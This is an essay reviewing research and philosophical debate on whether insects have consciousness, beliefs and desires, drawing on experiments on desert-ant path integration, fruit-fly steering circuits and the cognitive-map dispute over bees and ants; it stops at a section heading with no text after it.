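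In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review work on emotion, prediction, attention, sleep and the distinction between self and other. They think the evidence for insect consciousness is growing, but concede that there is still no formal certainty. Even for humans, researchers disagree about which combination of abilities and brain functions produces consciousness.

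In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2025), Coombs and Trestman argue that vertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses) and arthropods independently evolved complex brains, along with traits for visually guided, targeted movement. This fits Klein and Barron's view that mobility drove the evolution of such brains. Klein and Barron left open in 2016 whether the insect and vertebrate control systems share an ancestor. If the systems evolved separately, the case for insect experience can't rest on shared ancestry and depends entirely on how similar the systems' functions are.

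The philosopher Walter Veit offers an alternative that starts from evaluation rather than a spatial model. He uses "pathological complexity" to mean, roughly, the difficulty of the trade-offs an animal's way of life imposes, such as whether to feed now or avoid danger. He proposes that consciousness evolved to handle these trade-offs, with pleasant and unpleasant feelings letting the animal compare different things on a single scale. A bee would then weigh a flower's sweet taste against a threat there.

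Christian de Weerd objects that researchers can't use evolutionary reasoning to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing without the experiments on people that Veit wants to move away from. Veit replies in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness* that he can use those experiments too, just as biologists who study the evolution of eyes use what they know about human eyes. He complains that researchers who base their theories mainly on people mistake human peculiarities for the basis of consciousness. Daichi Suzuki would put prediction first and doubts that consciousness is an adaptation. Keith Frankish suspects that Veit still treats experience as something private and inner, in the tradition of Descartes, which Veit denies.

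In his answer to de Weerd, Veit defends his method successfully but doesn't explain why a common currency has to be *felt*. A simple program can weigh food against danger on one scale. Veit leaves the most important distinction for insects, between conscious and unconscious evaluation, to a separate article.

### A point of view without attitudes

If Barron and Klein are right, a bee has a point of view. It experiences the world from where its body is and in relation to what its body needs. That would answer the objection that insects can't have beliefs because they lack awareness, but it wouldn't establish what, if anything, a bee believes.

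Barron and Klein's argument doesn't establish that insects have beliefs, partly because the model they attribute to insects may exist only from moment to moment, whereas a belief in Carruthers' sense can persist when the animal isn't using it. Merker quotes an Indian "scale of sentience" whose first two stages are "This" and "This is so", and he counts a creature at either stage as conscious. An animal at the first stage would have an experience without regarding anything as true. Belief could begin no earlier than the second stage, and an argument about the bare capacity for experience can't show that bees reach it.

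Klein and Barron's model includes needs, but a need can affect behaviour without the animal desiring any particular outcome, as when hunger alters a fly's response to sugar. Veit's account comes closer to desire as Carruthers now understands it, because both involve representing how good something is for the animal. But Carruthers allows that an animal can represent this value unconsciously, so evidence that a bee represents the value of nectar could support the claim that it desires nectar without showing that it feels anything.

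The difference also matters for ethics. Klein and Barron think that if insects are conscious, they have some moral standing, but how much we owe them depends on what they are conscious of. Klein and Barron would therefore grant some standing to an insect that had experiences but no desires, while Carruthers would think it had no claim to sympathy.

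## What a homing ant or a steering fly represents

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages alone on the salt pans of Tunisia, which are flat, almost featureless and too hot for scent trails. An ant may wander more than a hundred metres before it finds a dead insect to eat. It then walks almost straight home by path integration, using a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest, called the home vector. This is about the simplest behaviour that might involve a belief. To count as a belief, the home vector would have to be capable of being wrong and distinct from whatever sets the ant's goal.

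### The arithmetic of the home vector

Divide the outward trip into short steps. If step *i* has length *ℓᵢ* and heading *θᵢ*, measured anticlockwise from east, the ant's position relative to the nest is

*P* = Σ *ℓᵢ* (cos *θᵢ*, sin *θᵢ*),

and the home vector is −*P*.

Suppose an ant walks 10 m east from its nest and then 10 m north. The first leg adds (10, 0) and the second adds (0, 10), so the ant's position is (10, 10) and its home vector is (−10, −10). The nest is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 m away, to the south-west. Walking north first would give the same home vector. The ant only needs to keep two numbers (or something equivalent) up to date, and doesn't need to remember its route.

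The ant gets its headings mainly from the sky, and because the sun moves, it has to correct for the time of day. In *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass*, Gkanias and Webb (2025) propose a circuit that could do this. Clock neurons supply a predicted sun direction that moves 15 degrees an hour, and the compass subtracts it from the direction in which the insect sees the sun. The circuit can subtract angles using only multiplication and addition, because cos(*a* − *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b*. The proposal fits what researchers know of fly anatomy, but nobody has confirmed that the neurons work this way.

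If someone now carries this ant 5 m east, to unfamiliar ground, its home vector stays the same, so it walks from (15, 10) to (5, 0) and starts searching 5 m east of the nest. *Ant Navigation* calls this kind of displacement the most conclusive evidence that an animal integrates its path.

Real ants make the predicted error even on short trips. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, the feeder was only 125 cm from the nest. Ants that the experimenters carried 50 cm to the left or right first ran towards where the nest would have been. On average, they went about 48 cm (left) or 65 cm (right) before curving towards the real nest, so they eventually used other cues to correct the mistake. Ants also run farther when more of their vector remains. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*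 reports this for ants caught with about 8 m, 4 m or none of their vector left.

If an ant reaches the end of its home vector without finding the nest, it searches in loops around where the nest should be. Merkle, Knaden and Wehner, in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, note that the search is wider after a longer trip, when more errors have built up. The ant behaves as if it had a best estimate of the nest's position and some measure of how reliable that estimate is, although a simple rule that widens the search with distance would be enough to produce this behavior.

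### Ants on stilts

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested how ants measure distance by changing the length of their legs. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants there, glued pig bristles to the legs of some, and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They then released the ants, each carrying food, into a longer parallel channel and noted where the ants began to search for the nest. They tested the altered ants again after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their lengthened or shortened legs.

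| Legs | Centre of search, legs changed at the feeder | Centre of search, same legs out and back |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 10.20 m |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The two stilt results show why the error is evidence of a stored quantity. In both tests the ants had the same long legs, the same kind of channel in front of them and food in their jaws. The length of their legs on the way out differed, and this moved the search by almost 5 m. So when released, the ants must have kept something from the outward walk that determined how far they would go. Clumsiness or pain can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both tests.

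The ants don't literally count steps. The same team later filmed walking ants with a high-speed camera and measured how much the stilts lengthened their strides. The longer strides should have produced an overshoot of about 32 per cent, but the ants overshot by 50 per cent. Ants on stumps undershot by 44 per cent instead of the predicted 28. If the ants were counting strides, every group would also have stopped after the same number, but ants on stilts took about 1,066 and normal ants about 924. The team could not fully explain these gaps.

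The ants' stored record seems to track distance better than it tracks strides. An ant takes longer strides when it walks faster, and its estimate allows for this. It also measures distance accurately when it carries a heavy load, which would be surprising if it were measuring effort. If the record stood only for a number of strides, an ant on stilts could complete the right number and make no mistake. But if it stands for distance, the record is correct at the feeder and becomes false as the ant walks, because it changes by only about 6.7 m for every 10 m the ant covers.

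Dhein (2021), in *The Meaning of Meaning in Insect Navigation Research*, examines why this experiment convinced biologists that ants have information about distance. Dhein argues that biologists attribute content to a process when it reliably achieves a difficult goal, such as getting home by the most direct route, across varied circumstances. Ants on stilts that search 5 m beyond the nest haven't achieved that goal, but their failure still counts as evidence because they miss in the direction a distance record would produce, and because the same ants succeed once they have walked both ways on the same legs.

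Dhein compares the ant with a heat-seeking missile, which has the function of homing towards heat because it would change course to do so in many situations. As the comparison shows, this notion of a goal requires little. It explains what biologists accomplish when they talk about information in ants, but someone could accept that explanation and still deny that ants have beliefs.

### The vector and the goal

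A state can be wrong even if it isn't separate from a goal. The ant's vector might mean both "the nest is that way" and "go that way", like the hen's call in Millikan's example. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* describes an experiment that seems to support this. When experimenters carried ants from the feeder directly to their own nest entrance, the ants ignored its smell, the small landmarks around it and the nestmates running in and out. They hurried away for the full length of their home vector. The vector returns to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

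Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, found that the vector doesn't always control the ant in this way. A nest gives off carbon dioxide, and ants follow the plume to find the entrance. Spehr and colleagues caught ants at a feeder 12 m from the nest, let them run 2 m of their vector elsewhere, and put them down half a metre downwind of their own nest. More than 90 per cent ignored the plume and ran on, away from home. Of the ants that had run the whole vector, 97 per cent followed the plume.

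The more informative result came from ants that had run the full length of their home vector, failed to find the nest, and searched until they were 10 m from where the search began. Path integration continues during a search, so they again had a 10 m vector. But 70 per cent of them followed the plume into the nest. Two groups with vectors of equal length therefore responded differently to the same smell, depending on whether they were homing or searching.

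The searching ants had also spent longer in the heat, so Spehr and colleagues kept homing ants in sunny arenas for 10, 60 or 120 minutes. Twenty-six ants died during the two longer waits, but 76 to 80 per cent of the survivors in each group walked away from their nest. Ignoring plumes usually protects a homing ant from entering the wrong nest, which can be fatal. When searching ants met a foreign nest, a third of them went in, and the residents attacked them at once.

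If the ant has a single vector, the result is good evidence of separation, since the ant's current task changes what it does with the same kind of information. But Spehr and colleagues point out that the ant may have two vectors, one from foraging and one from searching, and only the first may block plume-following. Each vector could then belong to its own routine, and the experiment can't distinguish this possibility from the first.

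There is better evidence that one record serves two trips. After an ant enters the nest, it keeps its last home vector in long-term memory and can reverse it days later to return to the food. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* describes open-jaw experiments, in which researchers repeatedly moved ants from the food to a nearby release point before letting them go home. The ants never learned the direct way home from there, but their homeward direction shifted, and their next trips out to the food shifted by the same angle, although only the way home had changed.

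This is what we would expect if the ant uses one stored vector for both trips, reversing it for one of them. Carruthers' example of a bee that reverses the direction in its belief requires this kind of record. However, a general change in how the ant read its compass could also shift both directions, even if the ant stored two separate vectors.

### How a fly steers

Researchers have not yet recorded a goal direction in the brain of a desert ant, but they have recorded one in fruit flies. The fly's steering circuit lies mainly in the central complex and works roughly like this:

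1. EPG neurons act as a compass. Their activity forms a bump on a ring, and the bump moves round the ring as the fly turns.
2. FC2 neurons carry a goal direction as another bump of activity, in the same frame of reference as the compass.
3. PFL3 neurons receive both signals. One set drives turns to the left and another drives turns to the right, and the fly turns towards the side whose set is more active.

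Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, model the comparison by treating the heading and the goal as arrows. The right-turning set gets a copy of the heading arrow rotated 67.5 degrees to the right, and the left-turning set gets a copy rotated by the same amount to the left. Each set adds the goal arrow to its copy, and is more active when the resulting arrow is longer.

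Suppose the fly faces north and its goal is 30 degrees to the right. For the right-turning set, the two arrows are 37.5 degrees apart and add up to an arrow 1.89 units long, if each has length 1. For the left-turning set, they are 97.5 degrees apart and add up to only 1.32. The fly turns right. If activity grows with the square of the length, the difference between the sets is

4 sin 67.5° × sin(goal − heading),

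with angles measured clockwise. The difference is zero when the fly faces its goal, and changes sign when it turns too far. Westeinde and colleagues recorded a difference of roughly this shape in walking flies, and it predicted how fast they turned.

The formula also gives zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal. A fly with only this circuit might get stuck there, but real flies turn quickly. Another group of neurons, PFL2, is most active when the fly faces the wrong way. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 neurons artificially, flies turned faster, in directions that were hard to predict, and tended to step backwards. PFL2 neurons apparently turn the fly away from this heading, after which PFL3 neurons can steer it.

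Recordings alone could not show that FC2 activity sets the goal, since the activity might only reflect where the fly is already going. In 2024, Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues used light to activate FC2 neurons at chosen positions in the array. The flies turned and walked in the corresponding directions. The stimulation had changed the goal, and the flies used their own compass to work out which way to turn.

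The difference between information and goals has a fairly precise meaning in the steering circuit. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) defines a compass neuron's direction as the heading that makes it fire most. A goal neuron's direction is the heading at which the left and right turns driven by the steering neurons it excites cancel out. The compass activity has to change to match the fly's heading, whereas the fly has to turn to match the goal activity. This is much the same as the difference in direction of fit between a belief and a desire.

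The difference also doesn't depend on the details of the fly's wiring. Mitchell and Webb simulated a circuit with four compass neurons at irregular angles, five steering neurons and three goal neurons, and it steered successfully. The directions of the compass neurons must leave no gap of 180 degrees or more, and the same is true of the goal neurons. An insect with a differently wired circuit could still have a heading signal and a goal signal in the same sense.

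Indirect evidence suggests that ants have a goal signal too. They often stop, turn on the spot and look around. Freas and Wystrach (2026), in *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits*, built a model in which the ant's goal keeps influencing its turns during these pauses. The model predicts that turns towards the goal will be larger than turns away from it, especially when the ant is facing far from the goal. High-speed videos of an Australian desert ant showed this pattern. This suggests that a goal can persist while the ant isn't walking towards it, although the model assumes that the goal signal exists.

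### Returning to the edge of a smell

Walking steadily in one direction is a rather artificial goal. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) studied a goal that changes every few seconds. They glued hungry flies in place so that they walked on a floating ball in the dark. A stream of air kept a constant direction in the fly's virtual world. Whenever the fly walked into an invisible corridor, 50 mm wide in most tests, the air smelled of apple cider vinegar.

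These flies followed one edge of the odour corridor, staying inside for an average of 4.9 seconds before walking out again. Some then went hundreds of millimetres through clean air, but came back more directly than they had gone out. Random paths made from the flies' own turns and runs were much less efficient. This behaviour differs from the set of reflexes biologists have usually described, in which a fly surges upwind when it smells something and zigzags across the wind when it loses the smell.

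A fly could not have located the edge from the wind alone, because flies behaved the same way when the corridor lay at 45 or 90 degrees to the wind. The best evidence for memory comes from removing the corridor while the fly was outside it. The fly kept heading in the direction that had previously taken it back, even when this carried it hundreds of millimetres from where it had last smelled the odour. Siliciano and colleagues followed the flies for two minutes, and the bias towards that direction remained.

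The memory was also easy to change. After flies had followed a corridor slanting one way, they usually failed to follow a section slanting the other way. They tracked much better after one training session in which they smelled vinegar when they happened to walk in the new direction. When the experimenters instead replayed the smell at times unrelated to their movements, the flies soon lost the old bias.

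Siliciano and colleagues recorded the compass neurons (EPG) and goal neurons (FC2) simultaneously in six flies. While a fly was outside the corridor, its FC2 activity began to point back to the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, while its EPG activity continued to follow its heading. This is hard to explain if FC2 neurons only reflect what the fly is doing. Silencing either group of neurons made returns less successful.

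Inside the plume, however, FC2 activity lined up with the fly's current heading, so the neurons don't carry a remembered goal all the time. The flies also seem to store only the direction of the plume's edge, not its distance. An ant's home vector includes both, but storing only the direction makes sense for a plume that moves.

### Symbols, registration or a control loop

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks path integration shows that insect brains compute with symbols. On his view, a brain represents something when its processes match the structure of that thing and the animal uses the match to guide its behaviour. The ant's brain adds up movements in a way that matches how displacements add up on the ground. It has to add each new step to a running total, including totals it has never had before. Gallistel concludes that the brain must store the total in a form it can read and use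 in further calculations, as a computer stores a number. He doubts that changing the strengths of connections between neurons could store the total in this form.

The stilts experiment supports the claim about a stored total, but it doesn't show that the store resembles computer memory. Farquharson (2018) defends neural networks against Gallistel with a model that encodes vectors as continuous quantities and adds them. The wave of activity in Le Moël and colleagues' simulation could also do this, since adding two such waves produces a third that represents the sum of their vectors. The wave is a symbol if any stored state that later processes can read and combine counts as one, but path integration gives no reason to believe in symbols that are separate marks, like digits.

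The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a higher standard for representation in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He distinguishes representing something from registering information about it. A tree's rings register its age, and an animal's inner states can register many things in ways that help it survive. For Burge, perceptual representation begins with constancies, such as seeing a car as the same size while its image on the eye shrinks. He thinks we can't properly explain these abilities without saying that perceptions are accurate or inaccurate.

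On Burge's view, path integration alone is not enough for representation. We can say that a quantity in the ant varies with the distance walked, that natural selection preserved this arrangement because it brings ants home, and that the stilts disrupt it. Burge would see no need to add that the ant misrepresents the distance, because failing to perform a function, as a heart does when it stops, is different from being inaccurate.

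But a displaced ant's mistaken record of its position lets us predict where it will search, whereas a stopped heart doesn't lead its owner to a particular wrong place. The ant's odometer also corrects for the effect of speed on stride length, which is a little like a perceptual constancy. Burge could reply that the correction concerns the ant's own movement, not an object it perceives. That may be a good reason to deny that path integration is perception, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the vector represents anything, because memories and beliefs can represent things without being perceptions.

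Others see only a control loop, in which no step seems to require a mind. The fly's circuit is a good example. Westeinde and colleagues compare it to a servomechanism, a device that keeps something pointed at a target by measuring the difference between two angles and turning until the difference is zero.

This describes the steering accurately, but the loop's two angles have to come from somewhere. In the ant, one of them depends on a walk that ended before the loop began steering it home. In the fly outside the plume, the goal angle depends on where the fly last met a smell that is no longer there. A loop that responded only to present conditions could not produce either behaviour. Still, PFL3 neurons use a heading and a goal only to turn the fly, and although they can combine any heading with any goal direction, they combine only angles.

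### Whether a goal angle is a desire

The fly's goal angle lasts for seconds, or perhaps a few minutes. It could still be a desire, since a person's desire to scratch an itch may be just as brief. The goal angle has some of the other features we would expect of a desire. It is distinct from the fly's heading, and it can cause the fly to turn in either direction.

The content of the goal angle is a bigger problem for calling it a desire. A desire for vinegar is satisfied when the fly gets vinegar, but a goal angle is satisfied as soon as the fly faces the right way. When Mussells Pires and colleagues used light to give flies a new goal angle, the flies followed it although nothing they wanted lay in that direction. The goal angle is therefore more like an intention to go in some direction than a desire for what lies there. By Carruthers' later standard it isn't a desire either, unless the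 fly also represents how good it would be to arrive.

The angle may also combine information with instruction. Outside the plume, FC2 activity both indicates where the edge lies and steers the fly toward it. If there is a separate memory, it must come earlier in the circuit. Siliciano and colleagues suggest that the connections onto neurons such as FC2 store the angle, and that the fly's current state determines when the circuit uses it. Their results fit this, because the fly must retain the direction it learned on entering the plume during the few seconds it spends inside, when FC2 activity doesn't indicate that direction.

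An experimenter could test this by making the fly stop wanting food without giving it any new information about the plume. All the flies in the behavioural experiments had gone without food for 16 to 24 hours. Suppose the experimenter switched off a fly's hunger while it was outside the corridor, and the fly stopped trying to return. If the fly set off in the old direction when its hunger came back, with no new smell to guide it, it would have stored the direction as information, and hunger would have set the goal. If the fly had to learn the direction again, the information and the goal were probably never separate. Natural hunger takes hours to return, so the experimenter would have to turn it off and on by controlling the neurons that signal it.

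## Whether bees and ants have maps

A fly that has lost a plume of vinegar needs to remember only the direction back to it, for a minute or two. Bees and ants return to the same nest and feeding places for days, so they must store something that lasts longer. Since the 1980s, biologists have argued over whether this memory is a cognitive map, which records several locations in a single frame of reference so the animal can work out a route between any two of them.

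The dispute matters for belief because of the test of shared use. Suppose a bee has a map that includes its hive, a patch of clover and a pond. It can use the same record of the pond to reach water from the hive or the clover, and to get home from the pond. If the bee has only separate habits, it can't use what it learned on the way to the pond on any other trip, and it has nothing much like a belief about where the pond is.

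The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate mazes using something like a map, and the idea now has broad support for mammals. In *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues (2024) loosely describe a cognitive map as a coordinate system in which the animal can, in principle, represent any location. Insects might navigate without such a map, by matching remembered scenes or storing vectors.

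### Steering by remembered scenes

*Spatial Memory in Insect Navigation* (Collett, Chittka and Collett, 2013) describes how an ant on a habitual route can navigate by turning until what it sees best matches a scene it stored there earlier. Wood ants in the laboratory seem to make this comparison about every three seconds. They gradually veer off course by up to 70 degrees, then correct themselves with a quick, accurate turn.

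For example, suppose an ant facing its nest stored the height of the skyline in four directions: 1 ahead, 5 to the right, 2 behind and 3 to the left. It now sees 3 ahead, 1 to the right, 5 behind and 2 to the left. The root-mean-square difference between the two scenes is

√[((1 − 3)² + (5 − 1)² + (2 − 5)² + (3 − 2)²) / 4] ≈ 2.7.

If the ant makes a quarter turn to the right, the difference falls to zero and the nest is straight ahead. Real scenes never match perfectly, but the ant only has to find the best match, and it can do that without working out where it is.

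An insect can also compare its present view with one it stored at the goal, and move in the direction that should make the two more alike. This works even from places the insect has never visited, if the views there are similar enough to the one at the goal. In one experiment, researchers confined Australian desert ants to a small circle around their nest for two days, then released them outside it. The ants headed roughly towards the nest across ground they had never walked on. A new direct route is therefore weak evidence of a map unless the experimenter can rule out view-matching. A stored view of the nest can guide an ant home from many places, but it is useful only for getting to the nest.

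### Subtracting one vector from another

Patel and colleagues propose an intermediate model, which they call a vector map. In this model, the insect stores a separate home vector for each of several familiar places and combines two of them to travel between those places.

Suppose the clover is 300 m east of the hive, and the pond is 100 m east and 200 m north of it. The home vector from the clover is (−300, 0), and the home vector from the pond is (−100, −200). A bee at the clover that needs water can subtract the pond's vector from the clover's:

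(−300, 0) − (−100, −200) = (−200, 200).

This takes it about 283 m north-west, straight to the pond. The route via the hive is about 524 m. The bee can take a shortcut between any two places whose vectors it has stored, without having stored where they lie relative to each other. But it has to start from a place whose vector it can recall. With a full map, it could set a course from anywhere it could locate itself.

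A lost bee could also average the home vectors of two landmarks it recognises. The average is exactly the way home if the bee is halfway between the landmarks, and roughly right if it is near that point.

Some modellers think insects need even less. *The internal maps of insects* reports that recent models have converged on a small set of assumptions that explain a wide range of behaviour. In these models, the insect stores vectors and views but doesn't link them to each other, and never works out how one remembered place relates to another. The models don't fully explain some experimental results.

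### Displaced bees

In 1986, the American biologist James Gould reported evidence that honeybees have a map. He caught foragers leaving the hive for a familiar feeder, released them elsewhere in their territory, and found that they headed for the feeder by a new route. Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, reports that Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel, two leading researchers on insect navigation, did similar experiments and could not reproduce the result. They and other critics also argued that even if Gould was right about where the bees flew, the bees could have found their way without a map. For example, a bee might have steered by distant trees that it could see from both the release site and its usual route.

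Menzel later changed his mind. In an experiment his team published in 2000, some bees learned to visit a fixed feeder, while others visited a feeder that circled the hive once every three hours. The team caught bees from both groups and released them somewhere new. The bees from the fixed feeder flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. The team expected the bees from the moving feeder to take a long time to get home, because they had no fixed route to repeat, but they got home much faster than that on the first try. Menzel's team suggested that they had learned the landscape on their orientation flights, the exploratory trips that bees make before they start to forage.

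Observers could time these flights but soon lost sight of the bees. In 2005, Menzel's team published flights tracked with harmonic radar, which picks up a tiny transponder on the bee's back. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the procedure. The researchers caught a bee as it was about to leave a feeder, carried it in a dark box to another part of its territory, and released it. The bee first flew the vector that would have taken it home from the feeder, and then searched. Finally it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it could see neither when it began this last stage.

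Menzel (2023) reports in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* that about two thirds of the bees flew directly to the hive and one third went by way of the feeder. Only 10 per cent of the bees that took the feeder route landed at the feeder. Menzel thinks these bees were choosing between destinations, and says researchers have not found such a variety of shortcuts in ants.

The trip home by way of the feeder may not require a map. Collett and colleagues show the path of a homing desert ant released to one side of its feeder. The ant searched briefly, walked to the feeder, and took its usual route home. They suggest that the feeder attracted it as the start of the route, which would require only remembered views. Cruse and Wehner showed that their network, which has no map, could reproduce the radar results. Menzel's group accepted this but denied that it made the network the simpler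 explanation, since nobody knew how a bee's brain would implement either the network or a map.

Another of Menzel's radar experiments gives some support to both sides. When researchers moved bees that had learned to fly along a gravel road, the bees tended to follow other paths parallel to it. This suggests that familiar-looking scenes were guiding them. But the bees turned for home at many different places, so no single landmark could have triggered the homeward flight in all of them.

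### Bees with the wrong time of day

*Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether displaced bees were using home vectors stored for particular landmarks. Because insects correct their sun compass for the time of day, a bee whose internal clock is wrong by several hours should fly these vectors in the wrong direction, but directions it works out from the terrain will not be affected.

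The team caught bees as they left a feeder in a flat German field and anaesthetised some of them for six hours. Anaesthesia slows or stops a bee's internal clock. They then released all the bees at a site where the skyline rose no more than 2 degrees, about the limit of what a bee's eye can resolve. The anaesthetised bees set off at 24 degrees on average and the others at 322 degrees, a difference of 62 degrees. But once the bees had discovered they were flying the wrong way, the two groups did about equally well at getting home.

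| | Clock-shifted bees | Control bees |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to the hive | 19 of 24 | 11 of 13 |
| Mean time after the first flight | 154 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Mean distance after the first flight | 1,687 m | 1,452 m |

In a second experiment, with a row of bushes in view, the clock-shifted bees didn't even set off in the wrong direction, and 10 of 12 got home, compared with 7 of 8 controls. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. In the first experiment, the data were about as consistent with the shift lowering the success rate by up to 20 per cent as with it making no difference. But a large effect is unlikely, and there should have been one if the bees had been following sun-based vectors home.

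In the letter *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (2014), Cheung, Collett and colleagues object that Cheeseman's team tested only one alternative to a cognitive map. Bees can also match views without using the sun. Cheung's team built a virtual copy of the site and viewed it at the coarse resolution of a bee's eye. From two of the release sites, the panorama best matched the view from the feeder when they turned it roughly toward the hive.

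They also suspected that the anaesthetic had erased the home vector without shifting the bees' clock. A clock-shifted bee should have flown in the direction that happened to lead to the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment and 7 of the 12 in the second flew there first. These bees could have been following familiar views.

Menzel considers both points answered, because earlier work showed that the clock shift lasts for days and there is no evidence that bees can see detail as fine as the skyline in that field. However, the virtual reconstruction doesn't require a bee to make out individual trees. Each point in it is a shade of grey that depends on how much of that part of the view the trees cover, so a bee would only have to notice slight differences in brightness. Cheung and colleagues don't show that bees can notice such differences along a skyline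 so low.

Features on the ground may also have been enough to guide the bees. Bullinger, Greggers and Menzel (2023), in *Generalization of navigation memory in honeybees*, took bees from five home areas and released them in the same test area, which was unfamiliar to almost all of them. The bees' search flights differed in ways that partly reflected the channels, paths and other long ground features of their home areas. Bees evidently remember such features, but they could use that memory either to match views or to find their place on a map.

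Fred Dyer, who had repeated Gould's experiments and later signed Cheung's letter, told Scientific American that the clock-shift study was good evidence that the bees weren't adding vectors by the sun, but that it had not convinced him that they had a map. This seems right, because the study shows that something about the terrain corrected the bees' course, which would happen under either of the remaining explanations.

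### From a familiar view to a compass direction

View-matching may also involve more than linking a scene to a turn. Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues (2026), in *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories*, caught ants of two species just before they reached their nest, when their home vectors were close to zero. They mounted the ants on a trackball halfway along their familiar route and fixed them facing one of eight directions. Whichever way they faced, the ants tried to turn towards the route direction, so they could tell from the view whether to go left or right. They did not do this in unfamiliar surroundings.

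The researchers then used a mirror to make the sun appear on the opposite side of the sky. Six ants that faced at right angles to their route reversed their turns within a second, although the landmarks hadn't moved. This is what we would expect if the view sets a compass direction as the ant's goal. If the goal is east, an ant facing north turns right, but when the mirror makes its compass read south, east is to its left. If the view had triggered the turn directly, the mirror should have made no difference.

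Wystrach and colleagues conclude that views update an ant's goal heading, probably in the central complex, and that the ant then steers by its compass. They didn't record from the brain, but they tested 29 free-walking ants by using a mirror to shift the sun's apparent position by 135 degrees. The ants left their route and meandered, and a model built on this idea did much the same when its compass was shifted by the same amount.

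This might seem to conflict with Cheung's explanation of the clock-shifted bees. If views guide insects through the compass, why didn't a faulty compass lead the bees astray? The answer is that a constant error cancels out. Suppose the compass is wrong by *e*. When the bee's true heading is *h* and a view indicates that home is *t* degrees to the right, the bee stores the goal *h* + *e* + *t*. Later, at a true heading *k*, its compass reads *k* + *e*, so it turns by

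(*h* + *e* + *t*) − (*k* + *e*) = *h* + *t* − *k*,

which doesn't depend on *e*. The mirrored sun misled the ants because the error changed after they had set the goal. A clock-shifted bee has the same error throughout, so it could get home in this way without a map, if bees' brains work like the ants' in this respect.

However, the ant's goal heading does not include a distance, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the ant could use its route memories to reach places off the route.

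### Several home vectors in one bumblebee

A vector map would require insects to keep several vectors in long-term memory, and Patel and colleagues tested whether they do. Bumblebees walked from their hive into a round arena 150 cm across, with a feeder in the middle and no useful landmarks. A pattern of polarised light overhead served as their compass and stayed fixed for three days of training. On the test day, the researchers rotated the pattern by 90 degrees before the bees came in. A bee relying on that day's walk would head along the line to the real hive entrance, while one relying on its training would head at right angles to that line.

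Bees that the researchers carried straight to the feeder had no outward walk to integrate, but they still set off in straight lines. They followed the direction from training more often than bees that had walked there did. Their headings were quite scattered, but later tests made the case stronger. Over ten trips in one day, six bees first searched mainly where the hive should have been according to their training, and later mainly where it was.

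With another 13 bees, the researchers waited until each had gone the right way on two trips in a row, then carried it to the feeder on the next two. The bees mostly headed along the new line, which they could only have remembered from earlier trips. They also searched a little at the old location, so the new memory had not replaced the old one. Zhang and colleagues have since challenged the result, but in *Reply to Zhang et al*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) maintain that only parallel vector memories explain all the data.

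All these vectors led to the hive, so the bees had several records for one goal rather than one record for several goals, which is what shared use requires. No bee had to subtract one vector from another. There is some evidence that bees can combine vectors. Cheeseman and colleagues accept that bees trained to two feeders at once have done this, although they reject sun-based vectors as the explanation of their own results. The bumblebee experiment makes this ability more plausible by showing that a bee can keep more than one vector at a time.

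### One teacher and two traditions

Wehner and Menzel had the same doctoral supervisor, Martin Lindauer, and both finished their doctorates in 1967. In 1990 they jointly argued that neither ants nor bees have cognitive maps. Dhein asks how they later came to disagree, and finds that they largely agree about what a map would be, so confusion about the word doesn't explain it. As Wehner puts it, insects without a map know where to go but not where they are.

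Part of the explanation is the animals they chose. In 1968, Lindauer helped them travel to Israel to work on bees, but an orange orchard was blossoming beside the test site and the bees ignored the researchers' sugar water. Wehner noticed ants foraging alone nearby, and later built his career studying desert ants. Ants walk short distances on flat ground, so an experimenter can make two cues conflict and measure exactly how far each one shifts the ant's course. Research of this kind tends to divide navigation into separate mechanisms. Menzel stayed with honeybees, which learn quickly in the laboratory and fly over large, varied landscapes, and he looked for a central memory that would combine what they learned.

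Menzel argues that researchers who study ants on bare salt pans will find only limited strategies, and that a bee flying over fields and rivers sees a layout that no walking insect can see. Wehner suspects that people credit insects with maps because people would use maps themselves. Both arguments have some merit, but neither settles how bees navigate.

Dhein's history also weakens Knoll and Rey's tentative conclusion that honeybees represent things and desert ants do not. Their evidence about ants came mostly from Wehner's side of the dispute and their evidence about bees from Menzel's, so the contrast may partly reflect a difference between research groups.

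Dhein also thinks Wehner's approach ties information to motivation, much as Millikan's double-sided representations do, because an insect's current motivation determines which memories can affect its behaviour. That reason seems insufficient, since hunger also affects which memories a person acts on, yet a hungry person still remembers where the library is. Likewise, a change of motivation in Cruse and Wehner's network does not alter its food vectors, although its single-trip landmark memories do fit Dhein's description.

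### An experiment that could separate the models

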